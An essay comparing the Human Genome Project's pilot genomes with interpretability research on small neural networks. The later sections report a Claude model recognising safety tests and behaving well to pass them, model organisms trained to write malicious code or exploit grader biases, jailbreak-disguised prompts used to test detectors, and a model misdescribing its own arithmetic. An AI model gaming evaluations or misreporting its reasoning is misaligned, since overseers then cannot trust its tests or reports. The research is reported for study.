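The most heated argument of 1994 and 1995 was over whether to accept a less accurate human sequence to get it sooner. Waterston and Sulston knew that worm biologists were grateful for unfinished data, and thought human geneticists would be too. Sulston also argued that if the sequence was delayed, dozens of teams would keep hunting for single genes and together spend a great deal of money.

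Maynard Olson called Waterston's plan the first realistic one. But he and others feared that once a draft existed, everybody would lose interest in finishing it. Olson also worried that production would take money from new technology. By May 1995 he was generally satisfied that the plan would not harm the long-term goal, though he still had reservations about quality.

Lander objected to the timing because he thought Waterston and Sulston had not automated enough to increase their output twentyfold. He preferred to spend a couple of years building systems that could. This is a strong objection to relying on pilots, because a laboratory that runs well at 10 Mb a year may not work at 200 Mb. Mike Dexter, who led the British review of Sulston's proposal, later gave a simpler reason for waiting, that the machines and chemicals were getting cheaper.

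The funders mostly sided with the cautious. The Wellcome Trust gave Sulston about £60 million, enough for one-sixth of the genome instead of a third, and NIH gave Waterston a quarter of what he had requested for his first year. Collins still defended this caution when Sulston wrote his book, saying that some of the newer centres lacked experience and that insisting on quality at first had kept the project from ending up "with a mess". Watson thought the funders should have accepted the plan.

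Prices did fall as Dexter expected, from about 75 cents a letter to less than 15 cents in five years. At those prices, the whole genome would have cost $2.25 billion at the start and less than $450 million at the end. Sulston replied that he had never planned to sequence the whole genome at the start, since the first years would have gone mostly to mapping and building up capacity. He also pointed out that no miraculous technology had appeared and that the existing gel-based method had become more efficient. This was largely true up to 1998, when the new American plan described improvements so far as incremental. But Lander's caution also proved worthwhile, because his automated production lines later produced draft sequence very quickly.

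In October 1998 NIH and DOE planned to produce a "working draft" of the human genome by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence two years later. They had declined to fund a version of this plan three years earlier. The fear that nobody would finish the draft proved wrong for the human genome, but sequencers did leave many later vertebrate genomes as drafts.

### Other explanations for the human project's success

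Other developments may have mattered more than the yeast, worm and fly genomes. Venter's group sequenced the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* in 1995 with a whole-genome shotgun, and that success gave Celera its method. It had much less influence on the public project, which continued to sequence mapped clones.

Better machines probably did more than the small genomes to make sequencing the human genome practical. In the mid-1980s the biologist David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* argues that he would have been about right if technology had stood still. In 1999 Venter told Seachrist that the fly had taken the same number of people the same amount of time as *Haemophilus*. The fly's euchromatin is more than 60 times as long as the *Haemophilus* genome. Most of that gain must have come from automation, including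 Celera's new thin-tube sequencers, because the people and the basic strategy had changed little.

The sequencing machines' contribution partly overlapped with the worm project's, however. The worm groups were among the heaviest users of the older sequencers and had modified them to run 48 samples at once. Phil Green began writing his assembly software for the worm. Hillier and colleagues credit the worm project with showing that Sanger's method and mapped clones were practical for the human genome, a claim that covers the whole production process as well as the machines.

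Competition best explains why the project suddenly accelerated. When Venter announced his plan in May 1998, the public project was well behind. Russo reported in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Waterston later admitted the sequencing centres had by then produced a disappointing 10 percent of the human genome. The 6 percent given in the new plan counted only finished sequence. Sulston recognised at once that the public groups might have to sequence more first and leave more of the finishing until later, which was essentially what Waterston had proposed earlier.

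The yearly grants to sequencing centres listed in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* rose from a total of $23 million in 1996 to about $71 million in 1998 and $130 million in 1999. When NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust launched full-scale human sequencing in 1999, some researchers attributed the earlier target date partly to the race with the private sector, according to Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule*.

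The funders had turned down much the same plan from the same people in 1995. Celera's arrival was not the only change by 1998, because there was also more worm sequence and 180 Mb of human sequence. But neither total had grown suddenly that year, and the worm groups already had a good record in 1995. NHGRI said it sped up "partly because" of the worm, so competition from Celera could also have been a reason, though NHGRI's announcement of the worm genome did not mention it.

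The public project's ability to respond to competition came from work it had already done. In 1998 the Wellcome Trust raised the Sanger Centre's share of the human genome from a sixth to a third, as Wellcome Collection's *Sequencing proposal* records. The Trust could do this quickly because the centre already had trained staff, working software and a production line, much of which Sulston's group had built while sequencing the worm.

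## What has work on small neural networks shown about large ones?

Researchers who want to know how large AI models work also often start with small ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people design how a model learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained model's internals how it computes its outputs. Researchers have followed three findings from small models into much larger ones, with uneven success. The findings concern how models store information, continue a repeated pattern and add numbers.

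### Neural networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and its size usually means the number of parameters. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations, and each unit that produces one is a neuron.

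A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which have two main kinds of parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the activations at each token separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes features harder to find than if each neuron represented only one.

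### Five features in two dimensions

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed this in a toy model small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five features, each with a value from 0 to 1, into two numbers and then restore all five.

Each feature i has an arrow wᵢ in a plane. The network multiplies each arrow by its feature's value xᵢ and adds the results to get a single point h. It then restores feature j as

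ReLU(wⱼ · h + b)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, b is a constant, and wⱼ · h measures how far h lies in the direction of arrow j.

When most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged their arrows in a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring arrows are 144 degrees apart. If the arrows have length 1, an active feature adds about 0.31 (cos 72°) to each neighbour's output and about −0.81 (cos 144°) to each of the other two.

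ReLU removes the negative values. A negative b can cancel the 0.31, but it also lowers the output for the true feature, so the arrows have to be longer. If s is the square of their length, the network needs

s + b = 1

0.31s + b = 0

which gives s ≈ 1.45 and b ≈ −0.45. With these values, a single feature at full strength comes back as 1 and the other four as 0.

The errors, called interference, appear when two features are active together. If the two are neighbours, the network returns 1.45 for both. If they are two places apart, it returns 0 for both and 0.45 for the absent feature between them. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 2.3 percent of cases, so the network gains three features with few of these errors. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide in 81 percent of cases.

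The toy model proved that a network can learn superposition, but it was trained differently from a language model. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a follow-up from the same company, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) noted that the study had covered only training on unlimited data. A network that never sees the same example twice cannot memorise it, whereas language models learn from a finite amount of text.

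### Looking for the hidden features

If a language model uses superposition, its features are directions that researchers have to find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find them. It converts the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, keeps all but a few of them at zero, and learns to rebuild the original activations from those few. Researchers then look at the texts that make each number nonzero and try to describe what those texts have in common.

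In 2023 Anthropic's researchers applied this method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. In the run they studied most closely, they extracted 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. Many features were much easier to describe than the neurons. One responded to Arabic script, for example, and another to strings of DNA letters. A year later they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers artificially increased that feature's activation, the model brought up the bridge constantly.

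The method therefore worked on a model far larger than the first, in that it produced features people could describe. It was harder to tell whether these were the features the model used, because nobody has a list of the true ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that good features should at least be useful for a practical task, and chose recognising requests for harmful help.

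The researchers compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. One was a linear probe, which uses all the activations in one layer and learns how much weight to give each. The other could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. Some of the test prompts were disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training prompts.

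The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

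Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite result, because a detector that depends on a few meaningful features should be less easily misled by chance patterns in the training set. Arguably, they were testing this expectation more than the autoencoders. A model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many features, in which case no short list of features would capture it, even if each one were accurate. They acknowledged this possibility, but concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and gave work on them a lower priority.

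The autoencoders did help them find flaws in their data, such as a difference in how often prompts from two collections ended in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study of the same kind of task, found that simpler methods could often do this too. In that study, autoencoders beat the simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple detectors did not consistently improve the results.

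Small models also show that features do not carry over directly from one trained network to another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a 104,448-parameter transformer several times, from different starting weights, to check whether brackets match. An autoencoder trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's activations less accurately than guessing the average every time would have. After he rotated the second copy's activations to line up with the first's, the autoencoder worked almost as well on them as on the copy it was trained on.

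McCann got the same result with nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. His explanation, that the copies differ by a random rotation, is less convincing than the result, because he also reports that most of the autoencoders' feature directions matched closely before he rotated anything. McCann is an independent researcher and the preprint's sole author, and he says the main test still to do is on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

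### Following a computation in a large model

To learn how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show, researchers often use a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates what the MLP does instead of only describing the result. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used transcoders to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer, Austin. They considered the explanations satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

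In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a different method, also from Anthropic. It looks for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later in the text. Suppose that h(ℓ) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and h(final) is the list at the last layer. A small change in h(ℓ) causes a roughly proportional change in h(final), and a table of numbers called the Jacobian records how each entry affects each other entry. The researchers average this table over many positions in 1,000 texts:

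J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

The Jacobian lens multiplies the activations at layer ℓ by J(ℓ) to predict their typical effect on the last layer. The model's own final step then converts this prediction into a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one text.

Researchers gave the model a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other activations alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap is much stronger evidence than the word's appearance, because it shows that the model uses that direction to reach its answer.

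On 50 questions of this kind, the replacement produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failure could mean that the model reached the answer another way or that the lens had found the wrong direction.

The toy model influenced how Gurnee and colleagues describe their result. They treat activations as a sum of a few active directions from a set with many more directions than the space has dimensions, as in the pentagon. The word directions are a small part of that set. In any layer, they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, and usually no more than about 25 are strongly active at a time.

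That small part has a large influence on the answers in some tasks. In another test, with 90 questions, the researchers found the direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Replacing the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of cases, and replacing the remainder did so in 28 percent. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers, replacing it changed the answer as expected in only 6 percent of cases.

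Other tasks hardly depend on the word directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens therefore gives little insight into how the model writes Spanish. It also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, unless researchers extend it. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete.

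Anthropic invited outside comments on the work before publishing it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The replication is important because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of the Claude models.

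### Induction heads

Research on repeated patterns also began with very small transformers. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a comparison of models with no MLPs and different numbers of attention layers. With no attention layers, a model can only learn which token tends to follow which. With one, it can also use an earlier token to adjust its prediction. With two, it can use a pair of attention heads to continue a pattern it has never seen before.

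Suppose a text contains the name "Waterston", split into the tokens "Water" and "ston", and "Water" appears again later. At "ston", a head in the first layer has recorded that the previous token was "Water". At the second "Water", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, searches for a position with that record, finds "ston" and makes it the likely next token. The method needs two layers because the record must exist before another head can search for it. It works for any pair of tokens, including those in a name that never occurred in training.

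In 2022 Anthropic's researchers looked for the same mechanism in 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They measured how much better each model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it, which shows how well it uses the earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability late in the text as early in it, on average.

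The small models led the researchers to expect something specific in larger ones, and they found it. The one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, also lacked the jump. But the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models without MLPs, where the researchers could remove the heads and trace the effects. For the largest models they relied mostly on the timing, and something else the models learned in the same period could have contributed.

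### Two ways to add

The best-known small network for arithmetic adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, just as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this with 113 in place of 12.

The network had learned to turn each number into an angle. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, it can find the angle of their sum with a rule from school trigonometry:

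cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar rule holds for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

The network needs several circles, each with a different step size, because on a single circle neighbouring answers can lie only 360/113, or about 3.2, degrees apart, and a wrong answer can score 0.998. On a second circle with steps 40 times as large, those neighbouring answers are 127 degrees apart, and the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out.

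Later that year, another group found that very similar networks can learn a different method. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they take the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in the direction (A + B)/2, or exactly opposite, so it usually identifies the sum. This fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 have the same midpoint as 10 and 4, although the sums are 0 and 2. The network needs other circles to distinguish such cases.

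The group called the two methods "clock" and "pizza", and found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could affect which one it learned. Both methods can solve every problem correctly, so a researcher who understands one network cannot assume that another with the same score works the same way.

Language models learn to add ordinary numbers alongside everything else in their training text. In 2025 researchers reported that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers partly on circles and add them with something like the clock method. Anthropic's researchers described a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the approximate size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5. The last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10, so this part of the task resembles the toy network's, though the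 toy task did not require an estimate of size.

When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Dehaene and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a model's account of its arithmetic has little to do with how it got the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues could follow the order of steps in a longer problem, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 followed in later layers, and the correct answer, 49, came near the end. Intervening on the activations confirmed this order. But the lens does not show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21, which is the kind of step that Nanda and colleagues had explained. Replacing number words also worked poorly in a separate experiment. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the word directions, or the lens fails to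 find the right directions for them.

### Small models with a known answer

Researchers can check an interpretability method by trying it on a network they already understand. Toy models allow this, but they do not process real language, so several groups have trained small language models to be easy to understand. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers with few connections between their parts, which leaves small circuits that people can inspect. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits how many neurons are active.

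Their main model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, and allows only eight neurons per layer to be active at each token. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by an AI model. The researchers had another AI model describe what activates each neuron, then use only that description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 percent for random guessing.

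They then looked for the neurons that make the model predict "eat" in a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. Eleven neurons alone gave the word 95 percent of its original probability. Removing those 11 left it with about 20 percent, so other neurons could still partly support the prediction. In 14 of 15 further sentences, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95 percent.

In this model, each MLP's output is a sum of eight known directions, which is the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the right number of total and active features, then measured how close its directions came to the true ones, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

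| Method | Average match with the true directions |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 |

The autoencoder did poorly even though the conditions should have suited it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it can rebuild an output from convenient directions that the model does not use, whereas a transcoder also has to reproduce how the output depends on the input. This test may favour transcoders because their design is almost the same as the MLP's, but transcoders with a different design still did better.

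The same model provided a more realistic test of superposition than the pentagon, because its features came from training on text rather than from the researchers. The researchers still chose how much to compress the features. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs, which has eight times as many. Each original neuron was represented mainly by about 20 of the new ones, and each new neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. One new neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including parts of the body and expressions of time.

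Korznikov and colleagues hope that their design will work for larger models. In their experiments, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to maintain quality, but the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to match it. All of their models have five layers and were trained only on simple stories. The researchers say that models of this size cannot develop features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

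Even a tiny network may not match a simple explanation exactly. McCann's bracket-matching transformer is small enough for him to assign a role to every weight. A solution written by hand needs only 15 MLP neurons, but the trained network used all 256 in each layer. Its outputs also differed from those of the exact bracket-matching rule by 1.74 times the limit he had set in advance.

### Models with deliberate flaws

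Safety researchers also want to know whether interpretability can reveal flaws that a model does not show in ordinary use. They test this on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so they can check whether a method finds it. The results apply to other models only if deliberate flaws closely resemble accidental ones.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the training. They made 61 flawed models by training two language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, to have one of three harmless flaws: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained in each flaw in up to seven ways. They also made 96 "student" models, which learned a flaw by imitating another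 model's answers.

A flaw that appears more often is probably easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions of a model showed the same flaw about equally often. They then tried four methods, including the Jacobian lens. The table shows the results for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the model got its flaw | Flaw correctly identified |
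|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| As part of the model's original training on preferred answers | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preferred answers | 5.6% |

Researchers give most model organisms their flaw through extra training on example conversations or invented documents after the model is otherwise finished. Building the flaw into the original training is closer to how an accidental flaw would arise, and it usually made the flaw harder to find. Retraining the cake model on the same data in a different order changed the results very little, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

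Among the other training methods, the easiest one to detect varied with the flaw, the detection method and the original model. Mixing in unrelated data sometimes made a flaw easier to find, although earlier work had found that it hid flaws. The best results generally came from comparing the flawed model with a copy from before the flaw was added, but developers of a large commercial model often have no such copy.

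Szablewski and colleagues point out that their models are small and the flaws harmless, so the percentages may not hold for deception in a large model. Their results still weaken some of the evidence from larger models. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the Jacobian lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a Claude model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in another trained to exploit its graders' biases. Both models were given their flaws on purpose, and the lens might have shown much less if the same flaws had come from ordinary training.

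## Is a small neural network a pilot in the sense that a small genome was?

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often compare their work with biology. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that leading figures have called the field the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compares it with early molecular biology and genetics, whose subject must once have looked just as incomprehensible. It predicts that fully interpreting a network will take comparable effort.

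Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the field with genomics, which relies on a few model organisms, and ask what the *Drosophila* of interpretability should be. Sequoia Capital interviewed Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. The investor Roelof Botha suggested a parallel with the Human Genome Project, since biologists first read DNA and later learned to edit it. Ho replied, "We think about that analogy a lot."

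These comparisons are with model organisms in general or with the whole Human Genome Project, not with yeast, the worm and the fly as pilots, so the parallel with the pilots is still an untested argument. A small network would be a pilot in that sense if it shared parts with large ones, if researchers could check an explanation of it and foresee how much harder larger networks would be to explain, and if their tools carried over at a falling cost. It would also help if the small network were worth understanding for itself, as yeast was.

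### Shared parts without shared ancestors

Yeast, worms and humans have related genes because they inherited them from common ancestors. A network that starts from random weights inherits nothing, so a small network and a large one will have parts in common only if training leads both to the same solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the universality hypothesis as the claim that tasks have canonical solutions, which networks consistently learn. If it is true, results from a small model may apply directly to larger ones, although the paper warns that studies of a single small model may be too specific.

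Induction heads are the best evidence for universality in language models, since Anthropic's researchers found them in every transformer they examined that had more than one layer. Ho adds that networks for recognising images develop circuits much like those in the brain's visual cortex. A plausible reason for these similarities is that networks have limited numbers of parameters and can only do certain kinds of arithmetic, and a task may have few good solutions within those limits.

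But a task with few solutions can still have more than one, as the clock and pizza methods of addition show. The limits on a network also change with its size. A toy network with two dimensions has to squeeze its features together in a way that a network with thousands of dimensions may not.

Yeast is the closest parallel among the genomes. The proteins it shares with humans mostly do basic jobs such as copying DNA, and continuing a repeated pattern is a similarly basic job for a language model. But biologists had a good way to confirm a match. They could put one species' gene into another and see whether the cell still worked. The closest equivalent in the previous section's work on networks is McCann's experiment with rotated activations, but it transferred a measuring tool between networks rather than a working part.

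Networks do have ancestors when developers train a new model from a copy of an old one. Szablewski and colleagues use a method they call ancestor diffing to compare a flawed model's activations with those of the model it came from. This can help researchers follow changes from one version of a large model to the next. But the method can't connect a toy network to a large model, because the large model wasn't trained from a copy of the toy one.

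### What counts as a finished explanation?

The genome pilots mainly tested sequencing, which a neural network doesn't need. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights, activations and attention patterns. They start in a position like that of yeast biologists in 1996, who had a complete genome sequence and thousands of unfamiliar genes. The pilots were much less encouraging about working out what genes do, since a quarter of yeast's genes were still uncharacterised almost a decade later.

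A sequence also has a measurable error rate and completeness. For circuits, Sharkey and colleagues discuss three comparable standards. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour, complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes to it, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. A circuit's scores depend on how researchers test it. To see whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, they switch off the rest of the network, usually by fixing each part at its average activation. If they average over texts from the task itself, the "switched-off" parts still carry information about that kind of text, which makes the test easier than averaging over all the training text.

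Harder tests exist, but no method passes them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures the field can think of. The essay treats this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress. That is fair, but a test on which every method scores zero can't show which is better, so for now researchers have to rely on weaker tests.

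Researchers can measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations, but they don't know what a given error means for their understanding of the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that Neel Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and improved this measure, but didn't learn much about whether autoencoders would be useful. The human genome's limit of one wrong letter in 10,000 was useful because biologists could work out what that error rate meant for a gene.

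ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well it performs, worked out from its weights instead of by running examples. In its smallest case, a network with 10 parameters reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to point to the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller. The network compares two output scores, and ARC showed that the difference between them is always

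a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the larger coefficient is the one that guarantees the right answer. In the remaining two, the network is right everywhere only if the coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes in two thin wedges next to the line x₀ = x₁. Their angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle, so the error rate should be

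1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating it from examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete. It adds up how surprising the explanation's facts are, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss. Here ARC checked the signs of 10 weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), which coefficient was larger in four regions (4 bits), and that two pairs of coefficients matched to one part in 2,048 (11 bits each), for a total of 40 bits. ARC counts this as full understanding if training had to do about 40 bits' worth of selection to find the weights, which it thinks is plausible.

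| Parameters | Numbers the network reads | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One of them roughly stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, so this didn't explain how the trained network does the task.

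The fly genome project is the closest parallel to a small neural network used as a pilot. Celera could check its assembly because public groups had already finished 29 Mb of the fly genome by another method. Researchers can check interpretability methods similarly on networks they build by hand or train to have a known structure. No part of a large commercial model has a known structure to check against, and nobody has a second, slower method for working one out.

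### Does difficulty grow in a predictable way?

Biologists could foresee much of the difficulty of sequencing the human genome. They could calculate how many more gaps a longer genome would have, and critics could point out which human repeats the fly genome lacked.

ARC's way of explaining the 10-parameter network scales badly, because it goes through the regions one at a time and the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. For 32 parameters ARC had to look for approximate symmetries to shorten the work, and for 432 it had to change its approach. The step from small to large is also much bigger than in genomics. The human genome is 250 times as long as yeast's, while Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 20 million times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network that ARC failed to explain.

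Researchers do know some of the hazards. Those listed by Google DeepMind's team include features spread across several layers and models that work through many steps with outside tools. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part did. Biologists had the same problem when they deleted yeast genes that had duplicates. Small networks may be a reasonable place to study such hazards, if they occur there.

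The harder cases are behaviours that small networks don't have. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind's team says earlier models did not show such behaviour, so nobody could have practised studying it in a toy network.

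Developers can deliberately train a behaviour like this into a smaller model. This lets researchers study it sooner, but the doubts that Szablewski and colleagues raised about planted flaws then apply.

The closest parallel in genomics to what a small network leaves untested is the human genome's long duplications. Sequencing the fly couldn't show whether a method would handle them, but biologists at least knew to expect them. Researchers don't know what else a larger network does, so a method's failure on a small model is more informative than its success. A method that can't explain 432 parameters is unlikely to fully explain 9 billion.

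### Tools, costs and a target that keeps changing

Sparse autoencoders carried over to very large models in the sense that they still run. The summary of Ho's interview mentions a model with 671 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's team agrees that autoencoders kept working when researchers scaled them up. The team still found them most useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, simpler tools often do better. Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction it subtracted from Sonnet 4.5, and autoencoders did no better. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from autoencoders on their 1-billion-parameter models that they left the method out of their main results.

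The worm project is the best comparison for tools, because its software, its procedures and many of its staff went on to the human genome project. It also gave funders a price per letter of DNA, which they could multiply by 3 billion to estimate the price of the human genome. Interpretability has no similar way to estimate the work a large model would take. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a researcher can often fully understand one of the simple circuits in OpenAI's specially trained models in a day, but nobody knows how many circuits a large model contains or whether they could be separated as cleanly.

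Interpretability may come to need less human labour anyway. Google DeepMind's team reports that AI agents can now carry out some investigations by themselves. Such agents could speed up the field as automatic sequencers sped up genome sequencing. But sequencing managers could check an automated laboratory's output against a known error rate, and automated interpretability has no equally clear standard.

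The human genome also stayed the same. The worm and human maps took years to build and were still correct when the sequencers needed them. A gap that remained in 2004 was in the same place when the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium closed it in 2022. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, studied Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and the Claude 4.5 models in 2026. A catalogue of one model's features loses much of its value when developers replace the model, unless most of the features reappear in the next one.

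This is a strong objection to mapping a large model in detail, and it makes general methods and small, permanent test cases more attractive. ARC's 432-parameter network will be the same in ten years, and anyone can download it. But a programme that works up slowly from small networks also has to prepare for models that don't exist yet and may work differently.

### Is a toy network worth understanding for itself?

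Yeast was a safe pilot to fund because yeast biologists wanted its genome anyway. Few people need to know how a small neural network finds the second-largest of ten numbers, so most of the value of explaining that network depends on what carries over to larger ones.

Scientists may learn less than they hope even from a network trained on scientific data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reviews attempts to discover new science by interpreting such networks and finds mixed success. It argues that the method has a basic limitation, because it explains the model and not the world. Biologists who studied yeast proteins, by contrast, learned about real cells, whether or not human cells worked the same way.

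Research on small networks has had some practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford University, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. That discovery began with very small networks, and engineers could use it without completely understanding any large model. It's a good example, but the page was written to defend the field. Toy networks are also cheap. McCann, who works independently, could train his bracket-matching network many times, while the yeast genome cost at least $30 million, so a toy network can be worth its cost even if its benefits are much smaller.

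### Small models first, or frontier models directly?

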